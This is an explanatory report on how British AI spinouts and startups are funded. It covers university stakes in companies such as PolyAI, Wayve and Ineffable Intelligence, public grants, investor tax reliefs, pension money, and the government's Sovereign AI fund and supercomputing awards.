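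Of the four companies, PolyAI has the clearest link to a British research grant. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded a project on spoken dialogue systems in Young's group, and Su's papers from the time acknowledge the grant. But Su's own support came from the Cambridge Trust, which gives scholarships, and Taiwan's Ministry of Education, while Toshiba's research laboratory in Cambridge supported Wen.

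### Why PolyAI counts as a spinout

The Royal Academy of Engineering lists PolyAI as a Cambridge spinout. That doesn't mean Cambridge owns part of it, because Dealroom's definition of a spinout doesn't require the university to hold shares.

The public evidence suggests that Cambridge has no stake in PolyAI, but doesn't prove it. Cambridge Enterprise defines its portfolio as companies that it has lent to, holds shares in or has licensed technology to. PolyAI isn't in the portfolio on its website, but the website shows only a selection. The university's thirty-year investment history lists VocalIQ among its best-performing investments, but PolyAI isn't on its list of exits, which includes partial sales. PolyAI's filing history at Companies House shows that it issued new shares in 2022 and 2024, but not who received them. The shareholder lists in the confirmation statements that every British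 company must file each year should show whether Cambridge has a stake.

Wayve appears to be missing from the Royal Academy of Engineering's list of spinouts, though its link to Cambridge research looks at least as strong. The Academy names twenty investors, ranked by the total value of the spinout funding rounds they have joined since 2020. SoftBank joined Wayve's $1 billion round, worth about £800 million, which would have put it in the top ten, but it isn't named. The seven spinouts in the category that covers autonomous driving raised only £47 million in total from 2020 to 2025.

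Both companies date from 2017, and their founders had studied closely related problems for their Cambridge PhDs. There may be a good reason to count one and not the other, such as an unpublished agreement with the university. But the choice greatly affects the statistics. AI spinouts raised £3.1 billion from 2020 to 2025, and including Wayve's 2024 round alone would add about a quarter to the total.

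### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's career shows how hard it can be to trace an AI company to one university. He did his PhD at the University of Alberta in Canada, on programs that play the board game Go. In 2011 he came to UCL on a fellowship from the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, which funds such fellowships largely with government money. He joined DeepMind full time in 2013 and remained a professor at UCL.

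Silver co-wrote DeepMind's Atari paper and led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor, argued that AI systems would soon have little more to learn from human-made data and should learn mainly from their own experience.

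Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue that idea. Its stated aim is a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a statement from its lawyers, Cooley. The American venture firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the $1.1 billion round in April 2026, the largest seed round in European history. It valued the company at $5.1 billion including the new money, so the investors bought about 22%. Nvidia and Google also invested, Quartz (2026) reported. The British government invested through its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank, according to Muvija M of Reuters.

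UCL has not announced that it owns a stake in Ineffable or has licensed anything to it. UCL could have a claim to something Silver invented in his university post, depending on his contract. But he did most of the work that made him famous at DeepMind, so Google has the stronger claim to any inventions behind that work. The Royal Society fellowship is the British state's main identifiable contribution to his research, because he trained in Canada and then worked for a private employer.

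### What universities and taxpayers lose

The case that universities lose out depends on a few very large successes. The government's 2023 review recommended that universities take at most 10% of a software company. If UCL had owned 10% of Ineffable before its seed round, it would have held 7.8% after dilution, worth about $400 million (£300 million) on paper. In thirty years, Cambridge's venture funds have received £44.6 million from selling shares in companies of every kind, and 25 of the 65 investments they sold or closed returned nothing. A university that gets shares only when a company needs its licence is likely to miss many of the best AI companies.

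However, the calculation assumes that UCL had something to sell. Ineffable's investors were paying for Silver's ability and reputation, and a university can't demand shares just because a founder once studied or worked there. Hellmann and colleagues also found that large university stakes can make it harder to raise venture capital. If Cambridge had insisted on a quarter of Wayve in 2017, Kendall and Shah might have had more trouble raising money or founded the company somewhere else.

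Taxpayers can gain without owning shares. At 2025/26 rates, an employee in England on £100,000 a year generates about £46,000 in income tax and national insurance, including the employer's contribution. In two and a half years, that exceeds the average £114,000 of public money per student at the AI doctoral centres. But the gain is only the tax that Britain would not otherwise have collected. A founder who would otherwise have worked for Google in London would have paid much the same, while one who would have moved to California would have paid Britain almost nothing. The tax also depends on the jobs staying in the country, which is less certain if a company moves its headquarters to New York.

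Universities have more reason to complain than taxpayers about AI companies founded without a licence, because the tax from these companies goes to the Treasury and not to the department that trained the founders. In 2024/25, Cambridge Enterprise distributed £13.9 million to the university, its departments and its researchers. An AI company without a licence adds nothing to such payments unless it chooses to donate.

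Some of these companies still give money to universities. DeepMind has funded professorships at Cambridge and UCL, and Google donated to two Oxford departments when it bought the Oxford companies. PolyAI became a partner in the government's Spärck scholarships, which are to pay for at least 100 master's students in AI, according to Business Weekly's *Tech champions Flok Health, Darktrace and PolyAI lead £17.2m AI scholarship push* (2025). But gifts are a poor substitute for a regular income, because the donor decides how much to give and to which university, and the money tends to arrive after a company has become rich.

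Companies also train people, but those people don't necessarily return to universities. Vijay Badrinarayanan, who created SegNet with Kendall and Cipolla, later joined Wayve. The company has given engineers experience of putting a driverless system on public roads, which no university laboratory could offer. Britain benefits if those engineers go on to work or start companies there.

Universities can profit from companies founded without a university licence by buying shares in them, without claiming more intellectual property. Cambridge's funds invest between £20,000 and £500,000 at a time in companies with a strong connection to the university, and a founder's connection can be enough. They first invested in Cytora, which now makes AI software for insurers, in 2013. The university had made more than eight times its money by the time an American company bought Cytora in 2025.

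This approach has its own risks. By July 2025 the funds had invested £19.5 million in physical science companies, a group that includes software, and had received £12 million back. They valued their remaining shares at £28.7 million, which is a good result if those valuations hold. A university also has to invest early, because £500,000 would have bought only about 0.01% of Ineffable at its seed valuation. A university that backs founders before anyone else has valued their companies will lose money on many of them, but it will own a share of some successes without making its researchers negotiate for the right to leave.

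## Grants, tax reliefs and venture funds for young companies

A university idea usually needs money before there is a company to invest in. Private investors rarely put money in this early, so the first funding tends to come from the state or a charity. Individuals who get tax relief for investing often come next, followed by venture funds and, for a few companies, pension savings. Many companies skip steps or take them in a different order. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, half of the UK spinouts that have raised venture capital have also had a public grant at some point.

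### Money before there is a company

A proof-of-concept grant pays researchers to find out whether a result could become a product. A machine-learning group might use one to test whether a model trained on one hospital's scans also works at others. After the 2023 spinout review, the government created a £40 million fund for such grants over five years, open to every discipline. UKRI runs the fund and in 2025 awarded the first £9 million to 48 projects, about £188,000 each on average. Hickson reports that a recent call received more than 2,700 applications. If that was the call that funded the 48 projects, fewer than 2% of applications succeeded. In February 2026 UKRI announced that the next round would open on 4 March.

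Hickson wants UKRI to spend about £100 million a year on proof of concept, compared with an average of £8 million a year from the current fund. He would pay for it with new money or with part of the £4.5 billion that the government has promised the British Business Bank for growing companies, but not by cutting research. But UKRI spent at least £400 million in 2024/25 on helping research reach users, and some of that paid for similar work. Hickson could not establish how much of that went to future spinouts, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

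His evidence for the shortfall also comes largely from interviews with universities, which would receive the extra money. But his reasoning is sound. An investor who pays for an experiment before a company exists gets no shares in return, and if the experiment fails, the people who benefit most are others who learn not to try it. UKRI says its existing programmes meet the recommendation "in part". In response to the review, it plans first to explore expanding this funding, according to *Hickson review on university-investor relations* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson.

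Innovate UK's Innovation to Commercialisation of University Research (ICURe) programme sends researchers to ask potential customers what they need. In its main stage, a team has typically received up to £35,000 to cover a researcher's salary and travel for about three months. The team then presents its findings to a panel, which may advise it to form a company, license the technology or do more research. ICURe may suit AI software better than a grant for technical development, because a prototype is often quick to build and the main uncertainty is whether anyone will pay for it.

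An enterprise fellowship supports the founder. The Royal Society of Edinburgh's fellowship covers a year of academic salary and £10,000 of business support, and it has trained more than 266 people. The Royal Academy of Engineering offers fellowships through its Enterprise Hub, which has given £16 million in grants since 2013 and takes no shares. The Hub's members have since raised £3.8 billion, though the Hub selects founders who already look promising, and many of them would have raised money without it.

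### Innovate UK's change of direction

Once a company exists, it can apply to Innovate UK for funding. The agency's Smart grants were open to companies in any field until January 2025, when it paused the scheme (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Innovate UK is developing new funding and support packages for innovative SMEs*, 2025). Smart has since closed to new applications (Innovate UK, *Guidance for applying to specific funds*).

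Beauhurst's *Investment into Spinouts 2026* (2026) shows that the value of Innovate UK grants to spinouts halved in a year, from £173 million in 2024 to £87.1 million in 2025. The number of awards fell faster, from 454 to 206, so the average grant rose by 11% to £423,000. Beauhurst attributes part of the fall to the gap between the end of Smart and the opening of its replacement, Growth Catalyst, in July 2025.

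Growth Catalyst is a £130 million scheme, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Innovate UK* (2025). Unlike Smart, it gives grants only to companies that also receive money from a private investor Innovate UK has selected as a partner. Innovate UK set aside at least £100 million for the second round, which closed in February 2026 and was aimed at companies between seed and Series A. Each company could receive up to £900,000 for late-stage research and development, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Innovate UK Growth Catalyst*.

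Innovate UK's 2026 strategy, *Turning breakthrough ideas into industry giants*, promises companies small sums at risky early stages and larger ones as they prove themselves. The agency began moving to this model in April 2026. It names AI as one of six priority technologies and will concentrate on companies built on a significant scientific or engineering breakthrough. A company with a new way of training robots would probably fit that description, but one that adapts an existing language model for estate agents probably wouldn't.

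Requiring a private investor means that someone with their own money at risk has also judged the company worth backing. However, it could make public money as geographically concentrated as private money. Grants are currently spread more evenly across the country than equity investment. Spinouts from Oxford, Cambridge and London have raised 67% of the venture capital invested in UK spinouts founded since 2010. A good company in a city with few specialist investors may now miss out on both public and private money.

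### Tax relief for private investors

Angel investors are individuals who put their own money into young companies. They took part in 21% of spinouts' earliest investment rounds between 2022 and 2024, according to Hickson, and 87% of British angels use one of two tax reliefs. The Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme (SEIS) covers very new companies, and the Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS) covers somewhat older and larger ones. The government raised the company limits for EIS in April 2026.

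| | SEIS | EIS |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax relief | 50% of the investment | 30% of the investment |
| Investor's annual limit | £200,000 | £1 million, or £2 million if at least £1 million goes to knowledge-intensive companies |
| Most a company can raise | £250,000 in total | £10 million a year and £24 million in total |
| Limit for knowledge-intensive companies | No separate limit | £20 million a year and £40 million in total |
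| Company's gross assets before the investment | Up to £350,000 | Up to £30 million |

A company counts as knowledge-intensive if it spends heavily on research or innovation and meets further tests, such as employing enough highly qualified staff. Many AI spinouts should qualify.

An investor who pays income tax at 45% and puts £10,000 into a company under SEIS gets £5,000 off their tax bill. If the company fails, they can set the remaining £5,000 loss against their income and save another £2,250, so they lose £2,750 and the Treasury bears the rest. Under EIS they would lose £3,850. If the company succeeds and they have held the shares for at least three years, they normally pay no capital gains tax, so the Treasury gets no direct share of the gain.

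86% of angels say these terms make investors more willing to take risks. Nearly half of British unicorns (private companies that have reached a value of $1 billion) received EIS money earlier in their lives. Neither figure shows how much of the investment would have happened without the relief. Angels have a reason to praise a scheme that cuts their taxes, and a company good enough to become a unicorn might have found other backers. Hickson also sees a danger that the reliefs keep weak companies going, because investors who have already recovered much of their money can be more patient.

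The rules can also make it harder to close a deal quickly. Many seed funds and accelerators invest through agreements that give them shares later, at a discount to the price in the next round, so that they don't have to agree now on what a company with no sales is worth. According to Hickson, these agreements are incompatible with SEIS and EIS, which require a valuation. He wants the government to look for a way to use such agreements with the two schemes, and to consider a more generous SEIS for research-based companies.

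Spinouts use crowdfunding, in which many people buy small amounts of shares online, more than Hickson's interviews suggested. None of his interviewees mentioned it, and he suspected it was rare. Beauhurst found that the crowdfunding platform Crowdcube took part in 11 spinout deals in 2025, more than the university investor Cambridge Enterprise did.

### University-affiliated funds and the British Business Bank

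A university-affiliated fund is an investment fund or company formally linked to one or more universities, usually with outside money. Oxford Science Enterprises, which has £850 million, is the best-known example. Northern Gritstone has raised £362 million to invest mainly in spinouts from Manchester, Sheffield, Liverpool and Leeds. Parkwalk Advisors, which manages both EIS funds and funds for particular universities, has invested in 131 spinout funding rounds since 2020, more than any other investor.

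Oxford produced about four spinouts a year before the fund Oxford Science Enterprises started in 2015 and about 20 a year afterwards. Venture capital was also growing across the country in those years, so the increase can't all be attributed to the fund. Ulrichsen found that spinouts whose first deal included both their university and an affiliated fund later raised more venture capital than others. The funds may be good at helping companies, or universities and funds may agree on which companies look best. Ulrichsen calls for much more detailed research before anyone draws conclusions.

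The model has been slow to spread. Hickson knows of no substantial new affiliated fund since 2022 and doubts that every region could support one, because such a fund needs a steady supply of companies and some profitable sales to show investors. Smaller funds may be more realistic. Five universities in north-east England are putting £12.5 million into a seed fund called Inspire, and the regional authority is adding £10 million. But small funds struggle to pay for specialist staff, and they may have nothing left to invest when a successful company raises its next round.

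Some investors worry that a university fund judges its own university's ideas too kindly. Founders face a risk too, because outsiders may take it as a bad sign if the fund that knows a company best declines to invest.

The British Business Bank's Enterprise Capital Funds programme puts public money into funds run by newer managers, and its £285 million Regional Angels Programme supports early investment outside the areas where angel investors are concentrated. In 2026 the bank also planned to start backing funds of £1 million to £10 million through a scheme called Investor Pathways Capital. It has invested more than £250 million directly in 33 technology and life science companies, over half of them former university spinouts. The government's Sovereign AI fund makes its own investments in AI companies.

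The bank has joined spinout funding rounds worth a total of £892 million since 2020, which places it fourth in the Royal Academy of Engineering's list of spinout investors by value. That total includes other investors' money, so the ranking can make the bank's direct role look larger than it is.

Hickson questions whether the bank should have to cover its cost of capital on every kind of investment. A fund for very early-stage companies may lose money for years and still be worthwhile if it trains investors or produces companies of strategic value. But a bank free to ignore losses would find it easier to defend bad investments, so the government would need another way to judge its results.

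### Pension money

British pension savings are large enough to transform this market, but very little of the money reaches it. Under the Mansion House Accord, 17 pension providers agreed to put 5% of certain workplace pension funds into private assets, including shares in unlisted British companies. These funds are defined contribution schemes, in which a pension depends on how the saver's investments perform. Hickson expects these schemes to hold £1 trillion by 2030, so 5% would be about £50 billion. Providers that signed an earlier agreement had put only 0.36% of their funds into unlisted shares.

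Spinouts would get only a small part of the £50 billion, because private assets also include property and infrastructure. The small size of funds like Inspire is another obstacle. If a pension fund with £20 billion put 0.1% of its money into Inspire, it would be investing £20 million, almost as much as Inspire is due to hold in total. Pension reform may make this harder by merging schemes into larger ones that are less interested in small investments. Hickson therefore wants universities and fund managers to design larger funds that cover several regions or a whole sector.

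Ulrichsen compared the funds that make early investments in spinouts in five countries and found that pension schemes played a much smaller part in the UK than in the United States, Belgium, Switzerland and Sweden as a group. British companies attracted more than a third of European venture capital in 2023, but British institutions and individuals supplied only 11.4% of the money going into European venture funds. Foreign savers will receive much of the profit if those companies do well.

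### How much spinouts raised in 2025

The Royal Academy of Engineering reports that spinouts raised £1.3 billion in 2025, while Beauhurst reports £1.96 billion. The Academy's figure, from Dealroom, covers venture capital for companies that are headquartered in Britain and came from a British university. Beauhurst counts all equity investment, including crowdfunding, and also covers UK-based companies that use research from a foreign university.

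The two firms also disagree about which companies are spinouts. Beauhurst counts Synthesia, which raised £146 million, but Dealroom has removed it from its list. Beauhurst also includes £55.7 million raised by Oxa, which makes software for driverless vehicles. That round would have been among the year's eight largest in the Academy's report, but it isn't listed, either because Dealroom doesn't count Oxa as a spinout or because it classified the deal differently.

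Those two deals account for about £200 million of the £660 million gap. Small deals can't explain much of the rest. About half of Beauhurst's 384 deals were for less than £1 million, and together they can't have been worth much more than £120 million. Most of the remaining difference must come from larger deals that Dealroom left out because of the type of investment or company.

Both sources show a fall. Beauhurst's total was 45% lower than in 2024, but two very large deals, for the drug developers Autolus and Bicycle Therapeutics, made up more than a quarter of the 2024 total. Without them, the fall was about 27% or slightly less. The number of deals also dropped, from 466 to 384, the lowest since 2016. Dealroom's total was 12% below its 2020 level.

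Over the same year, venture funding for the rest of British technology grew by 46%, which the Academy attributes to AI and a recovery in financial technology. AI spinouts seem to have shared little in this growth. They raised £422 million in 2025, less than their average of about £517 million a year since 2020. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Dealroom now counts Synthesia's funding under the rest of technology. Even so, most of the new money for AI evidently went to companies that universities had no formal part in creating.

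Beauhurst attributes this to investors making fewer, larger investments in mature companies, while spinouts tend to be young and slow to reach the market. Ulrichsen puts total venture investment in spinouts at £2.9 billion in 2024. The pressure was greatest at Series A and B, where investment fell from £594 million in 2020 to £456 million in 2024. Investment at the earlier pre-seed and seed stages almost doubled between 2019 and 2024, to £195 million. More companies may therefore be getting started only to find too little money for their next round. Extra proof-of-concept grants wouldn't solve that problem and might increase the number of companies competing for later funding.

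### Whether public support works

Spinouts that raised seed money between 2010 and 2020 were slightly more likely than other British technology startups to reach each later round.

| Round reached after seed | Spinouts | Other UK startups |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Series B | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Series C | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Series D | 2.4% | 2.2% |

The Series C rate is 21% higher, as the Academy says, but the difference is 1.2 percentage points. The table doesn't show that public support caused it, because other startups can also get Innovate UK grants and EIS money. The two groups also do different kinds of work. Many spinouts develop drugs and need several rounds before they can sell anything, whereas a software company may become profitable or be acquired after its Series A. That company would count as a failure to convert, even if its founders and investors did very well.

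Comparisons between companies with and without grants have a similar weakness. Hickson reports that spinouts with additional grants are 25% more likely to be active today. But Innovate UK tries to choose the strongest applicants, and a company has to stay open to apply for a second grant.

Better studies compare companies that received grants with companies that didn't but were similar beforehand. Enrico Vanino, Stephen Roper and Bettina Becker did this for British firms that took part in publicly funded research projects between 2004 and 2016, including Innovate UK projects. The participants' employment and turnover grew about 6% faster than those of matched firms over the next three years, and 22% to 28% faster over six. Matching can account for size, industry and past growth, but not for a brilliant founder or a better idea, so these figures may still overstate the effect.

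The economist Sabrina Howell came closer to a true experiment by studying small US companies that applied to the Department of Energy for research grants. The department ranked applicants and funded those above a cut-off. Howell compared companies just above it with those just below, which should have been almost equally good. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Later grants of up to $1 million had little effect. Howell concluded that the first grant helped because it paid for a prototype, which reduced investors' uncertainty about the technology.

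The American companies were mostly in energy, so the result may not apply to British AI software, where prototypes are cheap. It is still a warning for Innovate UK, because the grants that worked went to companies before investors had committed, while Growth Catalyst requires an investor from the start. UKRI could run the same test on its proof-of-concept fund by following the applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

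### Companies formed too early

Universities told Hickson that grants open only to companies often lead researchers to incorporate too soon. Some founders become skilled at winning grants and adapt their plans to each new funding call. With a proof-of-concept grant, they could have stayed at the university for another year and dropped a bad idea with little loss. UKRI makes the same argument for its fund, saying it reduces the risk of "premature venture creation".

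The figures on small companies partly support this. Among spinouts founded between 2013 and 2019 that survived at least five years, Ulrichsen classed 30% as having limited growth, which generally meant no more than three employees and £100,000 of assets. Another 8% had raised no investment or did not appear in the investment databases. Hickson combines the two groups and suggests that reliance on grants may be one cause. But a company can stay small for many other reasons, and Ulrichsen points out that some small spinouts supply specialised products that larger industries need. The figures also don't show how developed each company's technology was when the company formed, so they can't establish that waiting would have helped.

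Ulrichsen also found that spinouts that had grants or accelerator places at the same time as private investment went on to employ more people than those whose grants and accelerator places all came before the investment. This fits Innovate UK's new approach, but Ulrichsen urges caution. Investors may have reached the best companies sooner, which would produce the same pattern even if the timing of a grant made no difference.

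Forming a company early gives founders more control and lets them settle the intellectual property before an investor appears, so a deal can close faster. Some investors like to join at the start and help choose the chief executive, and a university that made all founders wait would lose them. Others won't consider a company until it has a management team and customers.

How long founders wait to form a company should depend on what they still need to find out. A team that needs two more years of laboratory results gains little from owning a company in the meantime. An AI software team may learn more from its first paying customer than from another year of research, and many customers will sign a contract only with a company.

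## The government as shareholder and supplier of computing power

In April 2026 the British government began buying shares in individual AI companies through its venture fund, Sovereign AI. The fund also gives companies time on public supercomputers and runs a scheme that makes the government an early customer of AI startups. Doubleword, which researchers from UCL and Oxford founded in 2021, received computing time in April and a government contract in December.

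### How Sovereign AI works

In the June 2025 spending review, the Treasury set aside up to £500 million for a unit to "support the emergence of national AI champions" alongside the British Business Bank, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The venture capitalist James Wise became its chair, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The former science ministry launched the fund on 16 April 2026, and the Cabinet Office now announces its deals. The fund's investment staff include Joséphine Kant and Will Bushby.

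Only part of the £500 million is for buying shares. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, put support for research and development at £282 million. That probably comes out of the £500 million, which would leave at most £218 million for investment. The first research grants, for datasets and automated laboratories, ranged from $1.3 million to $12 million each, according to *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), a US government briefing for exporters.

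Sovereign AI usually invests £1 million to £10 million in a company, on the same terms as private investors, according to its *Backing British AI Startups*. A company can also get up to a million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most AI models train). Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within a working day and ten free visas for researchers. The fund will also pay the legal fees of a foreign startup that wants to become a British company, according to Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*.

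Wise's main commercial test is that a company "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success", he said in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). The fund started with five priority areas: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and safety. In October 2026 the Treasury added physical and industrial AI, such as robotics, according to Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026). Companies apply for computing time through an open competition. Assessors consider each company's strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for computing.

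The requirement to be British is loose. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), a company qualifies as anchored in the UK if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff are there. Odyssey, which received computing time, has British founders and a British research team but also operates in California. The rule lets companies do most of their growing abroad, though a stricter one might exclude some that could be persuaded to grow in Britain.

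### What the fund has backed

At least nine companies had sold shares to the fund by the end of November 2026.

| Company and product | Announced | Size of the whole round | Founders' university background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum, software for combining different AI chips | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg: doctorates from Cambridge |
| Ineffable Intelligence, AI that learns from experience | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | David Silver: doctorate from Alberta, professor at UCL |
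| Isomorphic Labs, drug design | By July 2026 | Not stated | Demis Hassabis: doctorate from UCL |
| CuspAI, new materials | July 2026 | $450 million | Max Welling, a co-founder: doctorate from Utrecht, professor at Amsterdam |
| OLIX, AI chips | July 2026 | At least 100 million (currency not stated) | James Dacombe: not stated |
| Augur, security | October 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Potential Sciences, chemistry | November 2026 | At least 10 million (currency not stated) | Hatem Helal: not stated |
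| Fractile, AI chips | November 2026 | Over £500 million | Walter Goodwin: doctorate from Oxford |
| Agon, defence | November 2026 | $70 million | Tristam Constant and Junaid Hussain: not stated |

At least four of the nine companies have a founder who took a doctorate or holds a post at a British university. The fund doesn't require a university licence or shareholding, so it can back the many AI founders whom spinout schemes miss. It clearly favours hardware. Callosum, OLIX and Fractile are all trying to make AI cheaper to run by changing the chips or how the chips work together.

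The table gives the size of each round because the fund doesn't disclose its own contributions, as EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reported. The British Business Bank disclosed that it put $20 million into Ineffable, less than 2% of the round, and the fund added an undisclosed sum. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) gave a valuation of over £5 billion for Fractile. At that price, £10 million would buy 0.2% of the company. The same amount would have bought nearly 3% of Agon, for which the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) gave a valuation of $450 million. The government's contribution to that round is also undisclosed, according to Wraight's *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026).

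Six more companies received computing time at the launch without selling shares: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Together they got more than three million GPU hours, worth about £14 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026). That averages about £2.3 million each. In return, some of them gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments, which is a chance to invest before others do. The right is worth having only if, when a company raises its next round, the fund still has money and £10 million still buys a useful stake.

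### One deal: Potential Sciences

Drug designers want to predict how a molecule will behave before anyone makes it. AI models can learn to do this from laboratory measurements, but these are slow and expensive to collect. Potential Sciences instead calculates a molecule's properties using quantum mechanics, the physics that governs electrons, and AI models can learn from the results. Accurate calculations of this type have long taken too much computing power to run at the scale needed to train AI models. Hatem Helal, the founder and chief executive, says the company rebuilt the software for GPUs and made it 100 times more efficient.

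The company announced its funding on 5 November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) described an "eight-figure" round, meaning between 10 million and just under 100 million. Sovereign AI invested alongside at least seven private funds, including Nauta Capital and Twin Path Ventures. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and Chris Gibson, a founder of the American drug company Recursion, also invested their own money.

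Suppose the company raised £15 million in the round, including £3 million from Sovereign AI, and was valued at £60 million including the new money. Sovereign AI would own 5%. If new investors bought 20% of the company in each of two later rounds, Sovereign AI's stake would fall to 3.2%, and the company would have to be worth about £94 million for taxpayers to get their £3 million back. The real figures could be very different, and without them nobody outside the deal can judge whether the government was a main backer or a minor one.

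The company also gets time on the government's supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. The fund valued its first awards at about £4.70 an hour. At that rate, the maximum of a million hours would be worth about £4.7 million, more than the investment in this example. Potential Sciences can turn GPU hours directly into training data, so it benefits much more from them than would a company whose main problem was finding customers.

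### The AI Research Resource

The computing time comes from the AI Research Resource, the UK's group of public AI supercomputers. The University of Bristol runs the largest, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Cambridge has a smaller machine, Dawn, with about 1,000 Intel chips, and the government has put £36 million into expanding the Cambridge site. Edinburgh is due to get a £750 million national supercomputer by 2030. It will combine several kinds of chip, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026). In 2025, the government aimed to expand the whole resource twentyfold.

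Academics get computing time mainly by applying to UKRI, which runs competitions for projects of different sizes. Some research programmes include an allocation of it. Companies can enter some of the same competitions or apply to Sovereign AI, which considers applications continuously and was talking to about 30 firms when it launched.

A company that used its full million hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly eight days, or 114 of its chips for a year. The first six awards total about three million hours, some 6% of what the machine could supply in a year running continuously, which leaves plenty for academics. But the fund said in April that it expected to allocate computing worth tens of millions of pounds during the year. If it gave out £50 million worth at the same rate, companies would use the equivalent of more than a fifth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, and researchers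 who already depend on companies for large experiments would notice that less was available to them.

Leading private laboratories operate on a much larger scale. The American company xAI said in 2025 that it had 200,000 GPUs at one site, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI. Business Matters magazine reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had cut its valuation to $1.25 trillion. Sovereign AI's original £500 million would buy about 0.05% of OpenAI at that valuation. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million of computing, model use and technical help to a new British biosecurity laboratory, about 14 times the value of Sovereign AI's first computing awards.

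Britain's public machines therefore can't train a rival to the largest models, but they can be decisive for a company with a smaller, specialised model, or one that needs to test an idea before investors will pay for computing.

### University laboratories and ARIA

The government is also paying universities to look for kinds of AI that need less computing. In June 2026 it awarded two new laboratories up to £60 million over six years (Young, 2026, *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper*). The money comes through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

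David Barber leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab at UCL, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. Most current models have similar designs and share weaknesses such as wrong answers to factual questions. SOFAIR will bring in mathematicians, statisticians and neuroscientists to design alternatives. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, under Jakob Foerster at Oxford, works with UCL and Imperial on how machines learn, especially on systems that adapt to unfamiliar situations. Both labs are meant to produce open-source tools that can run on widely available hardware, perhaps even home computers.

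Each laboratory also gets £2 million to recruit at least ten doctoral researchers, and the two will have computing time worth tens of millions of pounds. This partly answers the complaint that UKRI's recent AI doctoral centres neglected the foundations of the subject. But the total of £60 million is about £5 million a year for each laboratory, and Ineffable raised about 14 times that total in one funding round.

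Founders in Britain or California could build on an open-source SOFAIR model without negotiating with UCL. Britain therefore gains an advantage mainly through the people who did the work, if they stay. That is a reasonable risk in machine learning, where skill matters more than licences, but the laboratories' effect on British companies may never show up in spinout counts.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up in 2023 to fund unusually risky research, supports founders more directly. It pays outside organisations, including Entrepreneur First, to help scientists start companies. Its Scaling Compute programme aims to make AI hardware far cheaper, and it funded Fractile well before Sovereign AI bought shares in the company. In June 2026 the government promised at least £20 million to expand the Scaling Inference Lab, part of the same effort, according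 to Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms*. Inference means running a trained model, and new chip companies need somewhere to show that their hardware does it well.

### The government as customer and the autumn 2026 Budget

In August 2026 the government launched a £100 million competition that it said would help AI startups grow in Britain (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). Each company develops technology for a specific public-sector problem, tests it in real conditions and keeps the intellectual property. By December the scheme was worth £180 million, and the first two contracts had gone to Doubleword and the defence company Arondite (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026).

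Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to give government departments access to open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, running on computers in Britain. It will test the service first on the AI Research Resource. Arondite will make it easier for the armed forces to swap one AI model for another without replacing the systems underneath. For a young company, a contract like this may be worth more than an investment of the same size, because it brings in revenue without the founders giving up shares and lets other customers see that the product works.

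The government has also promised to buy chips that do not yet exist in quantity. In *A decisive shift to power British AI*, it set aside £400 million of the Edinburgh budget for chips, including £150 million for novel designs from startups and other innovative British firms. This advance commitment gives a chip designer's investors some assurance of a buyer.

John Healey's first Budget as chancellor, on 28 October 2026, included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Most of it was for security, including £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The main measures for companies were £60 million for Sovereign AI to invest, £60 million for its procurement scheme and a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security firms (HM Treasury, 2026, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for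 AI*). These total £145 million, about a fifth of the package. Another £18 million will pay for a chip design academy.

The Cabinet Office later said the increase for Sovereign AI was £140 million. The most likely explanation is that this combines the £60 million for investment with the £80 million added to the procurement scheme between August and December. That still leaves procurement with £20 million more than the Treasury announced before the Budget.

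### The case for public shareholding

Supporters argue that good companies leave Britain because they can't raise enough money there. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) makes this case and says companies have too often had to raise capital abroad. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee gave the same warning in *Bleeding to death* (2025), its report on science and technology companies that fail to grow in Britain.

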